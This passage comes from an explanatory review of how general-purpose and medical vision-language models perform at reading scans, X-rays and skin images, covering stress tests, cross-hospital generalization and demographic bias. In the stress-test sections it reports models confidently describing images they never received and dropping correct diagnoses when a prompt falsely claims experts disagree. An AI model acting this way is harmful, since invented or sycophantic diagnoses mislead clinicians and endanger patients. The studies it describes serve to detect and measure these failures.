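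A stronger network would need far more labelled scans of rare defects than most hospitals could gather. CHD-Bench is therefore good evidence for using a general-purpose model where labels are too scarce to train a decent classifier, but it provides little evidence about common diseases with large labelled collections. On the public CT scans, Gemini 4 Argon and an older program with hand-written rules each found 72% of defects, although the comparison is inexact because the labels differed slightly. Clinicians found 91%.

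Gemini 4 Argon's mean score fell from 0.56 to 0.45 when the team gave it a fixed set of slices and 3D views instead of letting it explore the scan, even though the fixed set gave it more images per case. Most of the other comparisons used fixed images, so they may have underestimated what the same models could do with a viewer.

Reliability remains a problem. The commercial models missed every defect in 22 to 27 per cent of the patients who had at least one. Gemini 4 Argon's median stated confidence in its false alarms was 95 per cent. Some of those alarms were defensible, such as reports of a hole between the ventricles in patients whose recorded diagnosis already includes one. Krishnan P and colleagues ran each model only once per scan, so the results don't show how often a model's answers would change between runs.

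Scores for other recent models depend just as much on the cases. In *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the exact diagnosis in 61 per cent of one set and 38 per cent of another. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 40 and 25 per cent. Two other studies tested models from the newest families for specific weaknesses. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, and *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) ran nine models on 31 October 2026.

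The comparisons that hospitals are likely to cite tested older models. GPT-5 had been out for seven months when Florea and colleagues published their results. Neuro-VL's main rival was eight months old, and GPT-6.2 Sol was already available. The wrist study, the cleanest comparison with a trained network, came out more than a year and a half after the models it tested. When Miki and colleagues wanted to repeat their runs in January 2026, Google had already withdrawn the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro they had used.

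A delay of that length can matter a great deal, since scores on the same 50 cases rose from 29 to 51 per cent between two Gemini versions. But newer models aren't always better at reading images. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on blood cells, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was still the most accurate model on version 2 of Radiology's Last Exam in mid-2026, ahead of several later ones. Of the studies described so far, only CHD-Bench compares GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models with a trained classifier on the same images. For fractures, polyps, mammograms and chest X-rays, a hospital would have to run that comparison itself.

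## Stress tests that show how the models go wrong

Stress tests can reveal more about how a model arrived at its answers than an accuracy score can. They have exposed different kinds of errors, which need different remedies.

### Removing or swapping the image

The simplest test is to ask about an image without sending one and see whether the model points out that it is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mirage* with 200 medical and non-medical questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that benchmarks often include, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

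When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro about scans, ECGs and skin photographs that did not exist, it reported illness more often than a normal result. Heart attack and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. If an upload failed in a hospital, such a model could return an urgent diagnosis for a file it never received.

The same behaviour inflates benchmark scores. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without any images. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned patterns in the questions, so a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

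Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. That drop overstates the problem, because the procedure also deletes questions that a model got right by luck. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on about half of the questions.

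How much the images matter also depends on the benchmark. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of cases published by medical journals. GPT-5 lost 13 percentage points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* set but fewer than 4 on the *JAMA* set. The team then picked 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and on which guessing would score 20 per cent. For another 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct.

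| Model | 175 questions: with image, % | Without image, % | Without image, wrong options replaced, % | 40 questions: original image, % | Substituted image, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o scored so low without the image because it usually declined to answer, which was the right response. The other three models did much better than chance until the researchers replaced the wrong options with random ones from other questions, so the original options had evidently contained clues to the answer.

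In 40 questions, the image was replaced with one that changed the correct answer. GPT-5 chose the new correct answer 52 per cent of the time, which is well above chance, so it was using the images, but not reliably. Gu and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as a sign of brittleness, though they concede that the new images may have been harder to read.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran a similar test on open models with yes-or-no questions. They repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. A system that reads the X-rays correctly will keep its answer if the right answer is the same for both patients and change it if the right answer is the opposite. The table covers only questions that each system answered correctly for the original X-ray. The last column gives Youden's J for the answers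 to the new X-rays, where 0 means they are no better than chance.

| System | Kept its answer when it should, % | Changed its answer when it should, % | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 86 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74 | 48 | 0.23 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76 | 54 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78 | 54 | 0.31 |
| Trained classifier (linear probe) | 82 | 60 | 0.42 |

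LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. A language model that received only the questions scored 55 per cent on the full set, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. The trained classifier followed the image most closely, but still failed to change about 40 per cent of the answers it should have changed. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels or subtle findings. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists were right 86 and 82 per cent of the time, while the systems were right 50 to 73 per cent of the time.

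Swapping the whole image changes everything in it. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* describes a more precise test on nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers used software to paint over a lesion with plausible healthy tissue. As a control, they painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. A model that reads the images correctly would report the lesion in the control image but not in the one where it was erased.

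The nine models were right about 83 to 89 per cent of the original images with lesions. But they also reported the lesion on 41 to 62 per cent of the images from which it had been erased, compared with 9 to 31 per cent of images that had never shown one. Faint traces of the lesions can't fully explain this. Specialists reviewed 36 of the erasures and accepted 20 as complete, and the models still reported the lesion on those 20 images 43 per cent of the time.

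None of the nine models reported a finding on a plain grey image, so the newest models may no longer make diagnoses when an image shows nothing, at least when the question is a simple yes or no. Their answers about real images still depend partly on something other than the lesion, perhaps the surrounding tissue or the question itself.

### Rewording or repeating the question

A radiologist would give the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" *PSF-Med* (2026) contains about 93,000 such pairs, and medical VLMs often gave contradictory answers to them. But consistent answers alone don't show that a model is good. Text-only models can score well on this test because they don't use the image, and some models that attended more to the diseased area changed their answers more often. Rewording tests are therefore most useful alongside tests that remove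 the image.

Developers can reduce the contradictions. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning made MedGemma 4B change its answer 70 per cent less often. The training rewarded accuracy as well as consistency, because a model rewarded only for consistency could learn to give the same answer every time.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested whether models would diagnose images that were never supplied. Claude diagnosed melanoma 94 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", but always declined when it mentioned a "skin lesion". GPT-5.4's invented diagnoses did not depend on this wording. For one type of patient, two-thirds of Claude's invented diagnoses came with an explanation that acknowledged the missing image. Hospital software that reads only the diagnosis field would miss that warning.

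*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether a doctor could expose a model's guesses by challenging them. The model answered 60 Italian exam questions, with either the real image or a blank one. When the prompt falsely claimed that other experts disagreed, the model abandoned 94 per cent of its diagnoses with the real image and 98 per cent with the blank one. When the prompt only expressed doubt, it abandoned 63 and 52 per cent respectively. Almost all the changes made the answer worse, and the challenges did not reveal which answers were guesses.

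The format of the question matters for recent models too. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, six cases in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers, the system passed one version and failed the other. Each system answered each version only once, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also found that accuracy varied greatly with the prompt and the way the researchers displayed the scans.

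### Negated findings

Radiology reports are full of denials such as "no effusion". "Effusion" and "no effusion" mean opposite things, but a contrastive model treats them as similar because they share most of their wording. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench to test this. In one task, the model finds images that show one thing but not another. In the other, it picks the right description from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) summarizes the result as near-chance performance with a strong bias towards affirmative statements.

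Models trained on medical data still handle negation poorly. *NAST* (2026) tested seven medical contrastive models, including BiomedCLIP, on affirmative and negated questions with the same structure, and all seven did worse on the negated ones. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes similar errors in CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, when users searched for images with "no pleural effusion".

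Models that answer in words have the same weakness. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 negated questions about general images and found a substantial drop in accuracy. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose. This is some reason to expect today's largest models to do better, but none of these studies tested the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

Negation matters for zero-shot diagnosis because CheXzero and similar models compare each image with a positive sentence and its negation. If the word "no" barely changes the text embedding, the two similarities are almost equal for every patient, and their difference is mostly noise. If the model instead scores the positive sentence too high by a constant amount, its probabilities are too high but its ranking of patients is unaffected, so a new cutoff would fix the problem. CheXzero's good results on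 chest X-rays suggest that it does distinguish the two sentences, probably because its training reports so often state that a finding is absent.

### Stray marks and shortcuts in trained classifiers

Vision-language models, like trained classifiers, can also respond to stray text or marks on an image, such as a ruler or a label, instead of to the disease. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* cites the case, documented by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on markings on the skin. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before photographing it, so a network can learn to associate ink with melanoma. Developers can check for this by cropping out the ink and seeing whether the score falls.

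Lotfinia and colleagues found another weakness in their trained classifier. It reported the finding in question 77 per cent of the time when they replaced the X-rays with random noise, and 84 per cent of the time when they used a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that had used the X-rays never reported a finding on either image. Gemma 4 usually refused to answer about the cat because there was no chest in the picture. A standard classifier cannot refuse unless its developers add a separate check for unsuitable images.

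### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers who check only a model's final answer can miss errors in how it read the image. Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the performance of zero-shot visual question answering*, also checked the explanations. They gave 928 ECG images to ChatGPT (the GPT-4 version of February 2024), Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and ViLT, a smaller model. Each model had to classify the images as showing a normal trace, an abnormal heartbeat, a current heart attack or a previous one.

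All three models were correct about 30 per cent of the time and tended to answer "normal". Calling every trace normal would have scored 31 per cent, so on accuracy alone they showed no useful skill.

Cardiologists then checked three parts of each ChatGPT explanation: the medical knowledge it drew on, its description of the trace, and the reasoning behind its choice. The knowledge and reasoning were rarely wrong. Most errors were in the description, where ChatGPT overlooked real abnormalities or reported ones that weren't there. False descriptions were common even when it chose the right answer. This is not surprising, since many of the right answers at this level of accuracy were probably luck. But a score based only on the choices would have hidden these errors.

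Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In one *ClinEdge* case, the patient's history was written to contradict the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but the reviewing doctors failed three of them for misreading the image. This is only one case from a small set chosen to be hard. No system indicated uncertainty on any case it failed, which fits the overconfidence seen in Radiology's Last Exam.

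Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably correct its errors. Gu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on two benchmarks for every model except o4-mini. When a model had misread the image, the extra reasoning often reinforced the mistake.

### Tubes and catheters on chest X-rays

Intensive care doctors use chest X-rays to check that tubes and catheters are in the right place. A breathing tube that sits too deep, for example, may ventilate only one lung. The task tests whether a model can notice the device and then judge where its tip lies.

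In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,813 X-rays from a public collection. The table lists the models' sensitivity, then specificity, for detecting each device.

| Device | X-rays showing it | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
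|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 1,276 | 0.53 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.91 |
| Feeding tube | 1,251 | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.83 | 0.57 / 0.86 |
| Central venous catheter | 4,707 | 0.63 / 0.17 | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.28 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter (in the lung artery) | 120 | 0.24 / 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.99 |

Gemini was good at finding breathing tubes, but no model was good at finding every device. Specificity for central venous catheters was very low in the first set but rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 on 200 X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. Güzel and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the catheters were in the first set, but specificity doesn't directly depend on how common a device is. A more likely reason is that only 106 X-rays in the first set lacked such a catheter, and 103 of those showed another device that a model could mistake for one.

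The models did no better than chance at judging whether tubes and catheters were correctly placed, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.41 to 0.53. Claude missed all 10 misplaced breathing tubes, all 38 misplaced feeding tubes and 340 of 347 misplaced central venous catheters. Its accuracy on breathing tubes was still 99 per cent because so few were misplaced. Gemini flagged six of the 10 misplaced breathing tubes, but it also flagged 78 per cent of the correctly placed ones.

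Two radiologists on the research team then read 377 of the X-rays, which the team had selected to include more misplaced devices. They did not see the correct labels or the models' answers. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Task | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube present | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Feeding tube present | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
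| Central venous catheter present | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Swan–Ganz catheter present | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Breathing tube position | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Feeding tube position | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Central venous catheter position | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The radiologists did better than every model on every task, and 33 of the 42 pairwise differences were statistically significant. But they also found position hard to judge, especially for feeding tubes, where they often disagreed with each other. They worked on laptops without zoom or contrast controls, to match what the models received, and would probably do better at a hospital workstation.

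Prompt wording had a large effect on sensitivity. On 103 X-rays, GPT-4o's sensitivity for breathing tubes was 0.32 with a short prompt and 0.80 with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. For feeding tubes, its sensitivity ranged from 0.24 to 0.85. The short prompt worked best for Swan–Ganz catheters, raising Gemini's sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.70, so no single prompt worked best for every device. Higher sensitivity may also have come with more false alarms.

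The team also ran the same prompt three times on 50 X-rays. GPT-4o's agreement with itself was 0.30 for breathing tubes and 0.20 for feeding tubes, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude's agreement was 0.85 and 0.79, respectively. Gemini was consistent on breathing tubes (0.92) but not on feeding tubes (0.38).

Güzel and colleagues did not test a trained classifier. They cite an earlier study in which software built for the task raised radiologists' accuracy on misplaced breathing tubes from 79 to 89 per cent, and stress that their results don't apply to such products.

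### Failures of seeing, knowledge and threshold

A wrong diagnosis can come from a badly placed cutoff, as with CLIP in the polyp study. This is the easiest failure to fix, because a clinic needs only some labelled images to choose a better cutoff. A new cutoff won't help when the scores carry no information, as with the flat confidence figures in the wrist study. Asking the model to be more cautious isn't enough either. Güzel and colleagues told Claude to choose "abnormal" whenever it was unsure about a device's position, and it still called almost every device normal.

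Recent general-purpose models seem to have less trouble with medical knowledge than with reading images. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 radiology questions in text and 198 with images. GPT-5.2 answered 91 per cent of the text questions correctly but only 72 per cent of the image questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98 and 86 per cent. All five models did better on the text questions, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

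Older medical models sometimes lacked more basic knowledge. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) tested whether four of them, including LLaVA-Med, could tell a correct caption from one with a random wrong term, such as a caption calling a plain X-ray an arteriogram. None could do so reliably. More medical training might fix that kind of error, but it would do little for a model that has learned about the disease and still misses it on the scan.

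Liu and colleagues also found that all five models named the type of scan and the body part correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, but identified the abnormality in only 68 to 88 per cent of cases. The errors in judging tube positions and the misplaced boxes in the wrist study also suggest that models have trouble with fine visual detail. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that blank images impaired the models' descriptions and reasoning much more than their recall of medical facts.

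Sometimes a model picks up the right information but doesn't use it in its answer. *MedProb* (2026) describes a case where a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal signals, recovered the correct diagnosis after the model got it wrong. Training such a classifier requires labelled examples. Its benefit is also easy to overstate, because similar classifiers were right about two-thirds of the time even with blank images.

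Developers can also train models to rely more on the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the rate of unfounded answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent, but it also made the models refuse to answer questions about some valid images.

The researchers who erased lesions trained a small open model, MedScope-4B, on their edited images. It reported only 10 per cent of the erased lesions and still recognised 85 per cent of the real ones. On images from new sources, however, it recognised only 48 per cent of real lesions, compared with 74 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Given unedited colonoscopy frames from the same patient, it was also no better than the model it was built from at distinguishing those with a polyp from those without. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, did better on such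 frames from a hospital that had supplied no training data. It outperformed two of the three commercial models on these frames, but its training required images that experts had already labelled.

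## Whether results hold across hospitals and patient groups

Trained classifiers often lose accuracy when they are used at a new hospital. A common argument is that zero-shot models should lose less, because nobody fitted them to one hospital's labels. The few studies that tested both on the same new images support this argument only in part.

### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

A classifier learns whatever separates ill from healthy patients in its training images, and some of those differences are specific to the hospital where the images were taken. Scanners differ in contrast and sharpness, which shifts the classifier's scores, so a threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another. Patients at a screening clinic have milder disease than those at a referral centre. Labelling habits also differ, and one radiologist may record a faint shadow that another would ignore. A classifier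 can also learn local shortcuts, such as recognising images from the portable X-ray machine that a hospital uses only for its sickest patients.

The losses can be large. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained small classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral. Each classifier used features from a different frozen image encoder. They trained the classifiers on 3,662 retinal photographs from India and tested them on 1,744 from a French hospital.

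| Encoder | Earlier training of the encoder | AUROC, India | AUROC, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.985 | 0.915 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Labelled everyday photographs | 0.981 | 0.745 |
| RETFound | Retinal images without labels | 0.983 | 0.697 |

All three classifiers learned from the same labels, so the difference between them comes from the encoders. MedSigLIP's image-text training may explain its smaller loss, but it also received four times as many pixels as the other two. Calibration was also worse in France. After Poyrazer and colleagues adjusted the temperature on Indian images, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.02 on average, but the same setting left a difference of 0.09 to 0.15 in France.

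*Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (2026) gives a similar figure for chest X-rays. Its trained ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.955 on children's X-rays from Guangzhou and 0.746 on a separate collection from the Radiological Society of North America.

### Both kinds of system on the same new images

*Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026) compares trained classifiers with zero-shot models on two public collections of retinal photographs. The team trained the classifiers on IDRiD, a set of 516 images from India, and then tested them on DeepDRiD without retraining. The zero-shot models received only a plain prompt.

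The share of diseased eyes differed between some of the test sets, so the table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities. The IDRiD scores for trained systems come from images held out of training.

| System | Use of IDRiD labels | IDRiD, % | DeepDRiD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 83.5 | 69.4 |
| Pixtral-Large | None | 77.5 | 61.0 |
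| MedGemma 1.5 4B | None | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| MedSigLIP | Fine-tuned | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| MedSigLIP | Linear probe | 94.0 | 83.9 |
| EyeCLIP (eye images and text) | Fine-tuned | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| ViT-L/16 (everyday photographs) | Fine-tuned | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| RETFound | Fine-tuned | 78.1 | 49.6 |

The three general-purpose models scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower on DeepDRiD than on IDRiD, although nobody had fitted them to IDRiD for this study. DeepDRiD may be harder, or these models may have seen IDRiD's public images in training. If DeepDRiD is harder, that also explains part of the trained networks' drop in score, so a lower score at a second site doesn't by itself prove that a classifier learned features specific to the first site.

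The gap between zero-shot and trained models narrowed from IDRiD to DeepDRiD for some pairs but not others. GPT-5.2 was 4 points behind ViT-L/16 on IDRiD and 4 points ahead on DeepDRiD. Gemini 3 Flash was 5 to 6 points behind the fine-tuned MedSigLIP on both datasets. MedGemma went from 10 points behind the fine-tuned MedSigLIP to slightly ahead, but was still 2 points behind MedSigLIP's linear probe. These small differences are uncertain because the zero-shot models were tested on a sample of 516 DeepDRiD images and the trained models on all 1,600.

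MedGemma's consistency probably comes more from its medical training than from the absence of local labels, since the general-purpose models had no local labels either. The trained networks were also trained on very little data. A classifier trained on many thousands of images from several hospitals might generalize much better to new hospitals than these did.

Some of the drop in performance came from the decision threshold. A linear probe on EyeCLIP's features detected 91 per cent of diseased eyes on IDRiD but only 21 per cent on DeepDRiD. Its AUROC on DeepDRiD was still 0.77, so a new cutoff could recover much of the lost sensitivity.

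The chest CT results don't support the argument. Hamamci and colleagues trained both CT-CLIP and the comparison model on scans from Istanbul, and CT-CLIP's lead was slightly smaller on American scans than on scans from Istanbul. CheXzero's PadChest result is harder to interpret because the trained network in that comparison had the advantage of learning from PadChest itself. The performance of general-purpose models can also change greatly on a new dataset, as their specificity for central venous catheters did in the chest-device study.

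Training on reports may teach models local habits, just as training on labels does. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the models' features to partly predict which folder of a collection an X-ray came from. The folders are only a rough stand-in for hospitals. Attempts to remove this information also reduced diagnostic performance, and the method that removed the most information reduced performance the most.

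### CheXzero's errors by sex, age and race

A model can keep its average accuracy at a new hospital and still perform poorly for some groups of patients there. Yang, Liu and colleagues examined this problem in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (*Science Advances*, 2025). They used five public collections of chest X-rays and tested mainly CheXzero.

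| Collection | Place | X-rays | From women, % | From Black patients, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 48 | 16 |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | 41 | 5 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 44 | Not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante | 160,736 | 50 | Not recorded |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi | 5,323 | 42 | Not recorded |

The main measure was underdiagnosis, which means wrongly classifying an ill patient as healthy. For a specific disease, the underdiagnosis rate is the share of cases the model misses. For the label "no finding", it is the share of ill patients to whom the model assigns that label.

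On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly cleared women more often than men, Black patients more often than other racial groups, and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than older ones. The rates were higher still for overlapping groups such as Black women. Rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, but the disparities also appeared on CheXpert, NIH and VinDr.

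Groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, which suggests that part of the disparity comes from using one cutoff for everyone. If the model gives young patients healthier scores overall, a single cutoff will miss more of the ill ones and correctly clear more of the healthy ones. A separate cutoff for each group could even out the rates of missed illness, but with more false alarms among young patients.

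Yang and colleagues then looked at 48 PadChest findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap between men and women in the share of cases missed exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 findings and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between the youngest adults and the over-80s exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. It was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, meaning the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 X-rays across all ages showed such a tube, so the most extreme figures are probably based on very few patients.

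The main comparison with doctors used 666 CheXpert X-rays that three radiologists had read. CheXzero's AUROC on three findings was between 0.917 and 0.938, and its performance was comparable to or better than the radiologists'. But on all three findings, its gaps between patient groups were larger than the radiologists', whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race, or race and sex combined.

The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these differences, which 666 X-rays can't justify. The test probably compared bootstrap resamples, and drawing more resamples makes such p-values smaller. If the test set has the same racial mix as the whole of CheXpert, only about 36 of its X-rays come from Black patients. Averaging the three radiologists' results may also have smoothed out chance gaps that remained in the single model's results. Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three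 radiologists on the 5,323 X-rays from Hanoi, and again found larger gaps for the model. This second comparison is stronger evidence because the set is much larger, but it can't test for racial gaps because the collection doesn't record race.

Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify patients' sex, age and race from CheXzero's features, then tested it on 480 X-rays balanced across these groups. It identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists were fairly good at judging sex, much worse at age and barely better than chance at race, but unlike the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, they had no practice at the task. The team suggests that the demographic information in the features might drive the underdiagnosis, but its presence there doesn't prove that the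 model uses it for diagnosis.

Naming the group in the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia", reduced the disparities for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. A hospital therefore can't rely on prompt wording to correct these disparities.

### Whether trained classifiers have the same gaps

Trained classifiers have these disparities too. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people with poor access to care, with the largest effect in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups.

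Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero directly with a trained DenseNet that had almost the same overall AUROC for "no finding" (0.84, against 0.85 for CheXzero). CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups for every attribute and task on test images from MIMIC, the collection it was trained on, but generally had larger gaps than the DenseNet on the other four collections. This is the opposite of what we would expect if zero-shot models held up better at new hospitals.

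Research on skin images shows that a fairness score can be misleading unless it is read alongside accuracy. In *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 (the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo) and the open model LLaVA-1.6 to sort 972 images into melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratoses. They also trained three networks on other images from the same collection.

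| System | Accuracy: women / men | Melanomas found: women / men | Melanomas found: under 40 / 40–59 / 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.36 / 0.41 |
| Swin-B (trained) | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.66 |
| VGG16 (trained) | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.57 |
| ResNet50 (trained) | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.24 |
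| Random guessing | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.29 |

Wan and colleagues rate ChatGPT-4 as unbiased by age and Swin-B as biased, because Swin-B recognised ordinary moles less often in patients under 40. Random guessing would also count as unbiased under their test. Swin-B classified at least 77 per cent of images correctly in every age group, while ChatGPT-4 classified no more than 51 per cent correctly in any. ChatGPT-4 identified more melanomas, but it misclassified 41 per cent of the benign keratoses as melanoma.

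A trained network's disparities can be large. The share of melanomas that VGG16 found differed by 21 percentage points between men and women. Its age gap may come from its training set, where melanoma made up 24 per cent of the images from under-40s and 39 per cent of those from people over 60. A network that picks up signs of age could learn to predict melanoma less often in younger patients. However, the test set had only 24 melanomas from under-40s, and the team ran each experiment once.

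### General-purpose models and patient groups

Results from more recent general-purpose models on chest X-rays have differed fairly little between the sexes. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2026. It used 1,500 CheXpert images for each of three conditions, with equal numbers of men and women. Haupt also led the wrist study.

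No model's sensitivity differed between men and women by more than 3.5 percentage points. The largest gap was in Gemini's specificity for an enlarged heart, which was 49% in men and 41% in women, so women without the condition got false alarms more often. Claude had a similar gap for fluid in the lungs (50% against 42%). With 27 comparisons, one or two such gaps could arise by chance.

Similar results for men and women did not make the models safe to use. Among patients with fluid in the lungs, GPT-5.4 detected the condition in 5 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women. Its confidence scores ranked patients well (AUROC 0.84), but it almost never answered "present".

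*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases. The researchers presented each case with the same images but eight different combinations of stated race and sex. They made 288 comparisons of accuracy and found 14 statistically significant differences, from which the paper concludes that the models are biased. But chance alone would produce about 14, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

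The paper also suggests that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias, since no significant differences occurred with it. That evidence is weak for the same reason. GPT-5's accuracy with images stayed between 48 and 51 per cent for every combination and prompt, so any effect of the labels on its accuracy was small.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, found effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It covers 25,380 assessments by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models changed some recommendations when the prompt stated the patient's race or sex. Claude rated the outlook slightly worse for Black patients than for White patients with the same X-ray. The largest shift on any graded scale was less than 6 per cent of one step.

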